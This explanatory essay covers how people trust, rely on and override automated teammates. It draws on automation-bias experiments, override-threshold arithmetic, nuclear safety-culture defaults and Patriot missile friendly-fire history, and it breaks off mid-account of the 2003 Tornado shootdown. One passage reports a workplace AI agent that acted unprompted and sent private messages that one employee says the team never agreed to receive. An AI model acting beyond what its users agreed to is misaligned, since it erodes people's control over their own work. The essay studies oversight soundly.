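# How group norms, accountability and training shape trust in automated teammates

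## What it means to trust, rely on and override an automated teammate

An automated teammate is a system that does part of a team's task and whose output the other members depend on. Examples include a monitoring aid in a cockpit, a program that screens X-rays for a hospital ward, and an AI agent that files bug reports for a group of programmers. The people who work with such a system have to decide when to follow it, when to check it and when to overrule it. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined those decisions for decades, but most of their research looks at one person and one machine. Few pilots, nurses or programmers decide alone. They have been trained by others, their colleagues expect certain things of them, and their employer may ask them to explain their decisions afterwards.

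Two pilots might fly with an automated aid that monitors the engine readings. When a reading leaves its normal range, the aid displays a message and an instruction, such as to shut down the left engine. The pilots can also read the gauges themselves.

*Trust* is what the pilots think and feel about the aid. John Lee and Katrina See gave the usual definition in 2004, describing trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach his or her goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts this definition. *Reliance* is acting on the aid's output. A captain who shuts down the left engine because of the message has relied on the aid, whatever the captain thinks of it. *Deference* is a narrower term for following the output without an independent check, or against one's own evidence. A captain who checks the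 gauge, sees the needle in the red and then shuts the engine down has relied on the aid without deferring to it. A pilot who leaves the engine running despite the message, or switches the aid off, *overrides* it.

How much people trust an aid can easily differ from how much they rely on it. Suppose the first officer has seen three false warnings in a month and thinks the aid is poor. The message appears during a busy descent, while she is talking to the tower. The airline's procedure is to carry out the instruction first and question it afterwards, so she relies on the aid completely despite her low trust in it. The captain may think the aid excellent and still read the gauge every time, because the chief pilot goes through the flight data. Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people receiving AI advice may have to rely on a system they do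 not much trust. Lee and See's model also allows for this, since trust is only one influence on the decision to rely, alongside self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task.

The ideal is *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. An aid might be right 99% of the time about oil pressure and 81% of the time in icing. A pilot who trusts it "about 90%" in both matches its average accuracy but trusts it too little about oil pressure and too much in icing. However, the National Academies committee points to conflicting results on whether calibration improves performance. The committee suggests that knowing where the machine is weak may help little if the person tends to fail on the same cases. It can also make sense to rely on an aid that does a job worse than the person would, if this frees the person for something more important.

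### An experiment with and without an aid

An experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick shows how much more a person can rely on a system than their opinion of it would suggest. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and whenever a gauge, or three gauges at once, went into a red zone. There were 100 of these events over the session.

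Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and displayed what to do. The other half had only the map and the gauges. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right. The aid then gave no message for six events and a wrong message on six other occasions, when the map or the gauges contradicted it.

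An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not report it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the system although better evidence was available. The aided students did this an average of 3.92 times out of six. Nearly a quarter did it every time, and only one student never did. Skitka and her colleagues call the tendency behind both errors *automation bias*, which means using a system's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself.

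Yet the aided group did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked, the aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students (83.03 against 71.85). They gave just over two fewer on the six events the aid failed to report. On the six events where the aid gave wrong instructions, they gave nearly four fewer, since the totals imply that the unaided students got practically all of those right. These two losses reduced the aided group's advantage from about eleven correct responses to five.

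Whether the aid was worth having therefore depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If a mistake on one of the twelve occasions when the aid failed does more than about 1.8 times the damage of an ordinary mistake, the students were better off without it. Nobody can say whether it does in a game with buttons, but in a real cockpit, a fault that the monitoring system misses could easily do more damage than that.

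Afterwards, the students guessed that the aid had reported about 81% of events, on average, when it had reported 94%. They underrated it but still followed it and made errors that checking the gauges would have prevented, much like the first officer on her busy descent. However, a guess about reliability is not quite the same as trust, and Skitka's text and table are inconsistent on whether students who rated the aid more highly made more errors or fewer. The participants were also undergraduates earning course credit, with no lives at stake.

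The aid did not significantly improve people's joystick tracking, and they found the session just as difficult as the unaided group did. The experiment doesn't show why people followed the wrong instructions. They may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the message anyway. Skitka also tried adding a second crew member, but it did little to help.

### How researchers measure reliance now

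In newer experiments, researchers try to separate good reliance from bad, case by case. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 such experiments, most from 2023 to 2025. In 20 of them, participants decided alone, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their decision. The older scoring method counts *over-reliance* (accepting wrong advice) and *under-reliance* (rejecting correct advice). It cannot distinguish someone who was already right and agreed with the AI from someone who was wrong and switched to the AI's correct answer.

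About half of the studies now use a pair of ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong initial answer and correct AI advice in which the person switched to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a correct initial answer and wrong AI advice in which the person kept their answer.

In an invented example, a pilot judges 100 engine readings, first alone and then with the aid's verdict on the screen. On 68 readings both are right, and on two both are wrong. On 20 the pilot is wrong at first and the aid is right. The pilot switches to the aid's answer in 15 of these, so relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. On the last ten the pilot is right at first and the aid is wrong. The pilot keeps the right answer in four of these, so relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. The pilot's accuracy rises from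 78 correct without the aid to 87 with it (68 + 15 + 4), but this improvement hides the six correct judgements the pilot abandoned when the aid contradicted them.

Both ratios require a first answer from the person and advice from the machine. An omission error has neither, because no message appears and nobody looks. The newer measures are therefore better suited to a doctor getting a second opinion than to a crew watching for trouble. They also come mostly from studies of laypeople and online workers, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies. Many researchers also hand out questionnaires on trust and confidence, but Raees and Papangelis find that the answers do not necessarily show whether people relied on the AI when they should have.

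### Tool or teammate

A system can give advice without being a teammate. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of 76 studies, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) looked for systems that direct their own behaviour to some degree, have their own role, and work with people towards a shared objective that neither side reaches alone, which excludes a calculator. A contributor to the forum of the *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*, part of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, makes a similar distinction, calling automation that a human has to supervise a tool and saying that a system begins to be a teammate when it makes decisions within some domain and can also coordinate with others. People who defend the word "teammate" often cite search-and-rescue dogs, which are part of the team even though nobody mistakes them for humans or puts them in command.

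In practice, it is hard to distinguish a teammate from a tool. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 papers that report experiments on "human-AI teams". In the most common type, with 18 studies, one AI assisted one person, who typically made the final decision. Hughes and Habli found it difficult to explain how that AI was more than a tool. They calculate that 46% of the studies would be excluded if a teammate must have abilities of its own and people must also perceive it as a teammate.

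Some researchers would rather not call machines "teammates". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) recounts that Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on interface design, has called for "powerful tool-like appliances" instead of autonomous teammates. He worries that responsibility, which is clear when a person uses a tool, blurs when the machine is a partner. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports the further complaint that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities and neglect what computers do better. In the same article, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns that people may grow attached to human-like robots and credit them with a responsibility that they cannot bear. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass wrote, "Simply put, robots fail as teammates," in a passage that Shneiderman quotes in *Hitting the Books*, an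 extract from his own book. They reasoned that the label leads people to expect a machine to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it does not.

The National Academies committee disagreed, arguing that thinking of people and AI as a team makes designers attend to how the roles fit together and how the members communicate. It also lets designers draw on more than three decades of research into what makes teams effective, which the committee thought AI developers too often ignore. But the committee also thought the human should generally have authority over the AI. The two camps disagree less about who should be in charge than about what to call the machine. The debate continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of journal essays.

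Workers also disagree about whether an AI agent is a teammate. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, interviewed 17 employees of a large technology company where more than 20 teams had a permanent AI agent that could post in their chats, edit their documents and file bugs without being asked. One of them insisted, "My teammates are humans." Another's team had given the agent a name and female pronouns. Qadri and colleagues think that neither "tool" nor "teammate" fits. A person starts a tool's action and sets its limits, but this agent often acted unprompted. Unlike the agent, a human teammate has a reputation to lose and can feel shame, and the usual ways of holding colleagues to account depend on that.

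The point about shame and reputation matters most for trust. The cockpit aid is a teammate in the thin sense that the pilots' work depends on its output, and most objections to the word do not apply to that sense. However, nobody can discipline the aid for a wrong message. The airline can discipline only the people who followed or overrode the aid, or those who bought and maintained it. Experiments can test whether a label such as "employee" makes people overlook this.

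### What the group adds

The group around pilots could change how they use an aid even if the aid, the pilots and their opinion of it stay the same. A *norm* is a shared expectation in a group about what members do or ought to do. Reading the gauge aloud before acting on a message may be routine on one fleet but look fussy on another where nobody does it. *Accountability* is the expectation that one will have to explain one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. If the airline investigates every override but never asks about instructions that crews followed, crews have an incentive to follow the aid, however good or bad it is. *Training* is the instruction and practice that an organisation gives people for the work. Among other things, it determines whether a crew has seen the aid fail before that happens in flight.

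Models of individual trust cover group norms and accountability only broadly. The reviews that the National Academies committee surveyed sort the influences on trust into the person, the technology and the environment, and they place norms and accountability under "environment" with everything else outside the person and the machine. The committee criticised the lack of research on organisational and social factors and partly blamed a narrow definition of trust. Many studies equate trust with whether a person accepts a system's output, which can be studied with one person and one system. Erin Chiou and John Lee's model, which the committee presents as an advance, also follows a single pair through repeated interactions. It does not cover groups of three or more, or distrust that spreads by reputation, although the committee believed that reputation, and even gossip, affects trust.

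The experiments have the same gap. In 34 of Hughes and Habli's 53 papers, the "team" was one human and one AI. No study had a leader outside the team, though at work that leader is often the person who asks for explanations. Norms are also hard to study in a laboratory because they take time to form, and Qadri and colleagues point out that the teams in such experiments are often strangers brought together for the study. Training has been studied more, probably because experimenters can vary it quickly. O'Neill and colleagues list it among the main variables in their 76 studies.

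The interviews by Qadri and colleagues suggest some of what laboratory studies miss. Several employees said the agent had to earn their trust, as a junior colleague would. One team confined the agent to low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where they could correct its mistakes. Employees who felt they had a say in how the agent joined their work tended to put up with its failures, while one who described it as "thrust upon us" disliked nearly everything it did unasked. Seventeen interviews at one firm cannot show how common these reactions are. The agent's developers are also among the paper's authors, although they had no part in the analysis.

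One employee complained that, as far as they could remember, nobody on the team had agreed to receive private messages from the agent. This complaint had little to do with how well the agent worked. The developers had made such messages opt-in, with a list of people the agent could contact. Qadri and colleagues trace the problem to the people involved, because whether such a safeguard works depends on how a team's administrator sets up the list and what the administrator tells everyone else about it.

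## Known risks, unknown risks and the default a group falls back on

When a monitoring aid displays an instruction to shut down an engine, the two pilots want to know how likely the aid is to be right. In ordinary flight, the airline may be able to tell them from its records. If they have just flown through volcanic ash, and nobody has done so with this aid before, the records are little help, but the pilots still have to follow the aid or override it.

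In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is so unusual that there are no similar instances to count. An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk, while the pilots in the ash face uncertainty.

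For a team with an automated teammate, a *known risk* is a possible harm for which the team has a usable probability. An *unknown risk* is one for which the team has no trustworthy probability, or one it has not thought of. Knight only briefly mentioned harms that nobody has thought of, describing them as events so unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Engineering X, a programme of the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering, gives them more weight. It considers established risk management methods generally effective, but points out that they depend on people seeing or imagining the uncertainties.

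Knight also conceded that someone facing a single decision turns an opinion into odds, such as seven chances in ten, and acts on them just as on measured odds. This seems to undo his distinction. But he doubted that intelligent people often treat a decision as completely isolated, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. That exception may cover the captain in the ash cloud, but it does not cover the airline, whose crews will meet many strange situations over the years, even if no two are alike. The concession also concerns only one person's opinion, whereas a captain and a first officer may turn the same evidence into different odds and still have to take a single course of action.

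### When the team has a usable probability

With a known risk, a team can work out when to override. Let *p* be the chance that the system is right, *F* the cost of following it when it is wrong, and *O* the cost of overriding it when it is right. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Following the system then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and overriding it has an expected cost of p × O. Overriding is cheaper when

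p × O < (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p < F / (F + O).

Suppose that following a wrong instruction does nine times as much damage as overriding a right one, so F = 9 and O = 1. The threshold is then 9/10, or 90%. If the system is right 94% of the time, following it does 0.06 × 9 = 0.54 units of damage on average and overriding it does 0.94, so the team should follow. If the system is right 85% of the time, following it does 1.35 units of damage and overriding it does 0.85, so the team should override, even though the system is usually right.

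*Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies the same kind of expected-value reasoning to the choice between a person and a machine for detecting failures. That calculation requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the value of each outcome, and how often failures occur. The override rule is simpler because p already includes most of this information.

The people making the decision must also know p. The students in Skitka's flight experiment thought their aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. If wrongly following the aid were nine times as bad as wrongly overriding it, a student who relied only on that estimate would have overridden the aid and done worse than by following it. The engineers who built a system may have a usable probability that the crew never learns.

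The team can often check whether the system is right before deciding. A perfect check, which always reveals whether the system is right, is worthwhile if the loss it causes is smaller than the expected loss from the best decision without it. For the system that is right 94% of the time, this means any loss below 0.54. The check is most valuable at the threshold, where following and overriding the system both have an expected loss of 0.9.

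Real checks are imperfect. Suppose a colleague who looks at the gauges catches 80% of wrong instructions but also objects to 10% of right ones. If the team overrides the system whenever she objects, the average loss is 0.108 from missed errors and 0.094 from needless overrides. The total is about 0.20, so asking her is worth up to 0.34. Another colleague catches only half of the wrong instructions and objects to 40% of the right ones. When he objects, the system is still right about 93% of the time, which is above the threshold, so the team should follow it anyway and didn't need to ask him.

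*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an analysis of when an AI agent should verify stored information before using it, points out that a check has no value if no result would change the decision. It also finds that demand for checks can grow as the stakes rise and then collapse. When the better of the two colleagues approves an instruction, for example, there is still a 1.4% chance that it is wrong. If following a wrong instruction is more than about 70 times as bad as a needless override, that risk is too high even with her approval, so the team should override without asking her.

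### What people do when they know the odds

Skitka tested whether people choose sensibly when they are told how reliable each source is. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer displayed a message that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time (Skitka gives the highest level as 99% in places), and the nearest airport was either close or far.

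Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student sided with the computer and −1 if the student sided with the gauges. The average was 0.01, so there was no overall bias towards the computer. Most students chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they split about evenly. The distance to the airport made no difference, which is consistent with the override rule. A distant airport makes it worse to shut down the wrong engine, whichever one that is, so F and O rise together and the threshold stays the same.

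Individual students differed in ways the average doesn't show. Their scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so many sided with the gauges in about two-thirds of their choices and many others sided with the computer about as often. Personality questionnaires explained little of this variation.

The scenario study also offers indirect evidence about why students in the flight experiment made so many commission errors. Skitka concludes that they mostly failed to look at the other evidence, rather than looking at it and discounting it. This is plausible, but the students in the scenario study had no aircraft to fly and unlimited time, and the experimenter had already pointed out the contradiction. A crew in a hurry might see both readings and still follow the computer.

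Picking the more reliable source is enough only when both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the computer is right 90% of the time, the gauges are right 80% of the time, and they disagree. The computer then has only about a 69% chance of being right, assuming that exactly one engine is failing, that either was equally likely to fail, and that the two sources err independently. A team with a threshold of 0.9 should therefore override the computer, even though it is more reliable than the gauges.

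Skitka ran two more scenario studies in which only one source indicated a problem. In one, 69 students imagined driving home while the car's computer and its gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. In the other, 61 students played the shift supervisor of a nuclear plant with the same kind of disagreement about the reactor. Again the students showed no average bias towards the computer, but they tended to believe whichever source indicated that they should act. In the reactor scenario, they chose to shut down about two-thirds of the time, whether the warning came from the computer or from the gauges.

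Skitka calls this a bias towards action. But the action in both scenarios was to stop, by pulling over or shutting down the reactor, so the studies cannot show whether the students preferred acting or preferred the safer state. Their choices also depended on the possible consequences. They favoured a shutdown more strongly when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity, and they lost their preference for pulling over when the neighbourhood was dangerous. If a release is much worse than a power cut, it makes sense to shut down even on the advice of the less reliable source.

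### When nobody has a usable probability

Now suppose that the conditions are new, and the team can say only that the system is right between 60% and 97% of the time. The costs are still 9 and 1, so the threshold of 0.9 falls within that range. The table gives the expected cost of 100 decisions under these conditions, including the option of a perfect check that costs 0.5 each time.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.97 |
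|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the system | 360 | 90 | 27 |
| Override it | 60 | 90 | 97 |
| Check first | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The override rule no longer gives an answer, because the team should follow the system at the top of the range and override it at the bottom. A perfect check would be worth running anywhere in the range if it meant a loss of less than 0.27, so a team whose check is thorough and stays under that limit can manage without knowing p. Not knowing p becomes a problem when checking is slow or expensive, or when the check is unreliable in the new conditions.

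A statistician might treat every value in the range as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.785 and favors overriding. A colleague who expects the system to cope about as well as usual might put 85% of the weight on 0.97 and the rest on 0.6, which gives an average of about 0.91 and favors following. Neither has any evidence for the weights. A more cautious member might compare the worst cases, which are 3.6 per decision for following and 0.97 for overriding, and choose to override. That is a reasonable way to decide, but it reflects a preference for caution that doesn't follow from the numbers.

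Few teams would work through this argument during a shift. Teams rely instead on a *default under uncertainty*, which is what a group does when it cannot tell whether proceeding is safe.

### Four defaults and one odd gauge

In a hypothetical control room, a crew is raising the power of a nuclear plant after unusual repairs. A computer aid that combines readings from hundreds of sensors displays "normal", but one coolant temperature gauge reads a little high, and nobody knows why.

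In ordinary operation, the aid's "normal" is correct 94% of the time, but the odd gauge reading should lower the crew's confidence. How much depends on how often the gauge reads oddly when the plant is normal. Suppose it does so 5% of the time, compared with 60% when something is wrong. If the gauge's errors are independent of the aid's, the chance that the plant is normal falls to about 57%. If the gauge instead reads oddly 40% of the time when the plant is normal, perhaps because the repairs disturbed it, the chance falls only to about 91%. With a threshold of 90%, the crew should stop in the first case and carry on in the second. Nobody has run the plant in this state before, so the crew can't tell which case it is in.

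A crew whose default is to *stop until shown safe* holds the reactor's power where it is and shuts the reactor down if it cannot explain the gauge reading, so whoever wants to continue has to explain it. A crew that *proceeds until shown unsafe* keeps raising the power and watches the gauge, so a worried operator has to prove that there is a fault. Engineers were in a similar position before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, when they had to convince managers that cold was dangerous.

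A crew that *follows the machine* also keeps raising the power, because the aid displays "normal". It therefore looks the same as a crew that proceeds until shown unsafe. If the aid instead displayed a fault while every gauge looked normal, the crew that follows the machine would shut down, while the other might wait for better evidence. A manager who has seen only one kind of disagreement between the aid and the gauges may therefore misjudge the crew's default.

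Finally, the crew could *ask the expert*, here an instrument engineer who is at home. She may know that this gauge often sticks after repairs, which would give the crew something close to a usable probability. Or she may never have seen the plant in this state, in which case the crew gets a guess that sounds more authoritative than its own. Either way, the call takes time, and the crew must hold the power or keep raising it in the meantime, so it still needs one of the other defaults.

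The gauges might also deserve less trust than the aid, because real operators have no guarantee that their instruments are right. In *Safety, Model, Culture*, Le Coze recalls the accident at the Texas City refinery, where sensors in a tower showed operators the wrong liquid level.

### How the nuclear industry writes down its default

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, described the default it wants in its 2014 *Safety Culture Common Language*. The document lists ten traits of a healthy safety culture and divides them into 40 attributes. NRC staff developed them with the industry and members of the public in four workshops. Concern about safety culture had grown after 2002, when investigators traced damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant partly to weaknesses in the plant's culture.

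One attribute, "Challenge the Unknown", calls for individuals to "stop when faced with uncertain conditions." They should then tell their supervisors, resolve the matter before continuing, and consult equipment experts where appropriate. The document also covers a case almost identical to the odd gauge. Staff should investigate an abnormal reading thoroughly before work goes on, rather than automatically assuming the instrument is faulty.

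Under another attribute, "Conservative Bias", staff must establish that an action is safe before they take it, but they can stop without showing that it is unsafe. Senior managers should reinforce the expectation that operators will shut down the reactor when its condition is uncertain. The licensed operators on shift have the authority and responsibility to put the plant in a safe state. The NRC thus combines two of the defaults, stopping first and asking the expert afterwards.

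The NRC defines safety culture as a commitment to put safety above competing goals such as production, schedule and cost. Following this norm reduces O in the override rule. Suppose lost production makes up three-quarters of the cost of a needless shutdown. If the crew ignores lost production, O falls from 1 to 0.25 and the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.973. The whole range from 0.6 to 0.97 is now below the threshold, so under this norm the crew should shut down wherever p lies in that range, even though nobody has learned anything new about the aid.

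The document's foreword describes it as information, not policy. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* sets a more general expectation that people will avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions. But the detailed traits have a practical use, because the NRC's *Inspection Manual* directs those who assess a plant's safety culture to look for evidence of all of them. None of these documents can establish how often a night-shift crew actually stops for one odd gauge reading.

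### Reducing, absorbing and creating uncertainty

People in the same organisation often prefer different defaults, partly because they belong to different professions. In *On the Importance of Culture for Safety*, Gudela Grote (2018) distinguishes three approaches to uncertainty and uses earlier work by Carroll to describe who tends to take each.

Engineers and executives tend to believe in *reducing* uncertainty. They plan and design the work to limit how much it can vary, using central control and standard procedures. Grote lists automation as a typical measure of this approach. Someone who thinks this way may see the aid as a way to remove human inconsistency from the control room, and may think that overriding it brings the inconsistency back.

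Operating staff, who deal with whatever the planners did not foresee, tend to believe in *absorbing* uncertainty. They expect surprises and want to be able to recover from them, which requires local authority and fast feedback. For automation, this means operators must be free to override the aid, find out soon afterwards whether they were right, and be able to run the plant without the aid.

Social scientists who advise organisations, such as human-factors specialists, are more likely to argue for *creating* uncertainty, by deliberately introducing variety, within limits, so that people learn. A nuclear plant team could feed the aid strange readings in a simulator and count how often it handles them correctly. Knight's uncertainty comes from a lack of similar cases to count, and these tests supply some before the crew needs them, provided that the simulator resembles the plant.

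The three groups could easily disagree about the odd gauge. The aid's designer might recommend following the aid and recalibrating the gauge later. The shift operator would hold the power steady and investigate, while the human-factors specialist might ask why nobody had rehearsed this start-up with a misleading gauge. All of them care about safety, so a manager cannot settle the disagreement by asking them to "put safety first".

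Grote thinks that no approach is best for every task. The nuclear power sector leans towards reducing uncertainty, health care towards absorbing it and oil exploration towards creating it, but each sector also contains tasks that need a different approach. A surgical team may perform a routine operation in the morning, for which standard procedures work well, and a complicated emergency operation in the afternoon, which needs both reliability and improvisation. It may then hold a debriefing where rank and rules matter little. Even the same task on the same ward may need different handling at night or when staff are short.

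In Grote's view, this makes a shared default more useful, because a team that often changes how it works needs something that stays the same. Grote quotes the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued in 1987 that shared assumptions let people act locally and stay coordinated, so that "compliance occurs without surveillance". Grote also recognises that shared assumptions can be wrong and are slow to change. For example, a crew that has tacitly agreed to trust the aid can be well coordinated even when that trust is misplaced.

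### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous systems with very few errors. In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarises the five practices that Weick and two colleagues identified in these organisations.

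The first is a preoccupation with failure. Members of these organisations assume the system can fail in ways they have not yet seen, and they study near misses and anomalies closely. If none turn up for a while, they suspect they aren't looking hard enough. They would welcome the odd gauge reading as information. They are also reluctant to simplify, so they would keep several explanations open and bring in people with different expertise to argue about them. They also practise sensitivity to operations, in which a small group always has a detailed picture of what the system is doing and asks whether the known inputs explain it.

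Commitment to resilience, the fourth practice, means that teams rehearse surprises and get used to improvising. The last practice gives members authority to make decisions within their own expertise, whatever their rank, and lets anyone raise an alarm and halt operations. This is a strong form of the stop default, since even the most junior member can invoke it. Dietterich would extend the same power to AI systems that notice a problem, including signs of overconfidence or inattention in the human team.

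These practices appeal to teams with automated teammates mainly because they address unknown risks directly. Dietterich reports that the US Navy adopted many of them for its Aegis cruisers after one of the ships shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Crews on these cruisers must also decide how to treat radar contacts they cannot identify. However, we cannot tell which practices made organisations successful from a description of the successful ones alone. We would also need to know how many organisations did the same things and still had accidents.

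Grote argues that many safety theories, including this one, rest on the idea that organisations must be able to switch between ways of working as conditions change, even though the theories seem to prescribe one approach for every organisation. On this reading, "anyone can halt operations" is a rule for moments of doubt, and the same organisation may run its routine work by strict procedure.

### The cost of stopping too often

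Stopping can also harm people. In the reactor scenario that Skitka gave to students, an emergency shutdown would dump thousands of gallons of water into the core and could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. In the table above, when the system is right 97% of the time, a team that always overrides it has a loss of 97, compared with 27 for a team that follows it. If most unfamiliar situations turn out to be harmless, a cautious team will repeatedly incur this extra loss and may never see the accident that would have justified it.

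Some tasks cannot be stopped safely. A pilot with smoke in the cabin cannot pause the flight, and a surgeon cannot leave a patient open while the team looks for an expert. "Stop until shown safe" only makes sense if somebody has decided beforehand which state is safe, such as a steady power level or being on the ground at the nearest runway, and even that state may be safe only for a while.

False alarms make the default even more harmful. Dietterich cites the South Wales Police, who used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms were wrong. Dietterich explains that this is typical when operators set a system to miss as few targets as possible. At a public event, staff could examine every alarm before anyone acted on it. Dietterich doubts that any organisation could arrange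 this for an officer with a body camera facing someone thought to be armed, and concludes that nobody should deploy the technology where the people around it can't handle its errors.

The same problem arises with AI agents that carry out long tasks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that human oversight is too expensive to apply to every small step, and that people should concentrate it where it matters most. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) puts this into a formula with three parts: the cost of steps the agent takes alone, the higher cost of steps it passes to a person, and a penalty for errors in the steps it takes alone. Letting the agent do more alone lowers the cost of human work but increases exposure to the agent's mistakes.

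Suppose a task has 50 steps, and each step costs 1 if the agent does it and 20 if a person does. Each error costs 100. The agent gets 1% of the 45 easy steps wrong and 30% of the five hard ones, while people make no errors. If the agent does everything, the expected cost is 245. If it hands the five hard steps to a person, the expected cost falls to 190. If it hands over every step, the cost is 1,000, about four times as much as when the agent does everything.

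The saving depends on knowing which five steps are hard. In untested conditions, the team may not know this, and an agent that relies on its own accuracy estimate may continue without stopping at the step where the estimate is wrong. *When Should Users Check?* suggests that future work should consider mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system is thought to be. This is a limited version of the stop default. The team chooses the stopping points by how much damage an error would do, which is often easier to judge than how likely the error is.

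A team can also recover some of what it loses by stopping if it investigates each stop and records the cause. After the crew has traced thirty unusual readings in start-ups like this one, it can count the cases and may find that the gauge sticks after repairs and that the aid was right nearly every time. It could then go back to the override rule and stop less often. A crew that carries on without investigating learns much more slowly, because it finds out that the aid was wrong only when the damage is visible.

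## Written policies that favour the machine or the human operator

An organisation's choice of settings and rules influences how much its staff rely on a system. Suppose an airline buys a monitoring aid that can shut down a faulty engine by itself. The airline can set the aid to act unless a pilot stops it, or to wait until a pilot confirms. This setting is the aid's *default operating mode*, and it determines what happens when the pilots are too busy to respond. The airline also decides how many people watch the aid and whether a first officer needs the captain's permission to override it. In simulator training, the airline can drill crews to carry out instructions quickly, or give them wrong instructions to see whether they notice.

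Permission matters because asking for it has a cost. In the earlier example, with F = 9 for following a wrong instruction and O = 1 for overriding a right one, the threshold for overriding was 90%. If each request for approval costs a further *c* in delay and argument, the team should override only when

p < (F − c) / (F + O).

With c = 1, the threshold drops to 80%, so a team should follow a system that is right 85% of the time. Without the approval rule, the team should override that system. If the team needs approval to *follow* the system rather than to override it, and c is still 1, the threshold rises to 100%, and the team should override any system that isn't perfect.

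These choices make up a *written policy*, which is what the organisation has formally told people to do. The norm that develops around the policy may go further or contradict it. Two American air-defence systems show how much the two can differ.

### How the Army came to prefer automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both follow objects with radar, help to identify them and guide missiles towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the two because the services run these similar systems under different rules. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot picks out threatening *tracks* (objects its radar is following) and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at any track that meets set criteria unless an operator halts it. Aegis has equivalent settings.

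The US Army originally told its Patriot missile units not to use the system's automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's history. Hawley had studied Patriot since the late 1970s and later worked as a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to misidentify. Early studies suggested that the software would handle ambiguous cases badly, and the guidance issued with the first units in 1984 reflected that concern.

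Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army was very pleased with the system. Hawley warned about the mode in a 1992 paper but "got nowhere" with the people who developed the system and its training. Kahn and colleagues point out that by 2002 an Army manual had made automatic engagement the default.

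The dates suggest that the written policy followed the practice. The norm also went further than the policy. The manual justified quick decisions about ballistic missiles by the very short time available. An earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", which made no exception for targets that were slower or harder to identify.

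Another written rule favoured the human operator but seems to have had very little effect. Military policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody clearly defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the controls.

### The deaths of 2003

Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the Tornado began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the Patriot crew. The crew's equipment then sent an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, which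 a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The Tornado's transponder didn't answer, probably because it had lost power without warning the airmen. The Patriot crew fired, and both airmen died.

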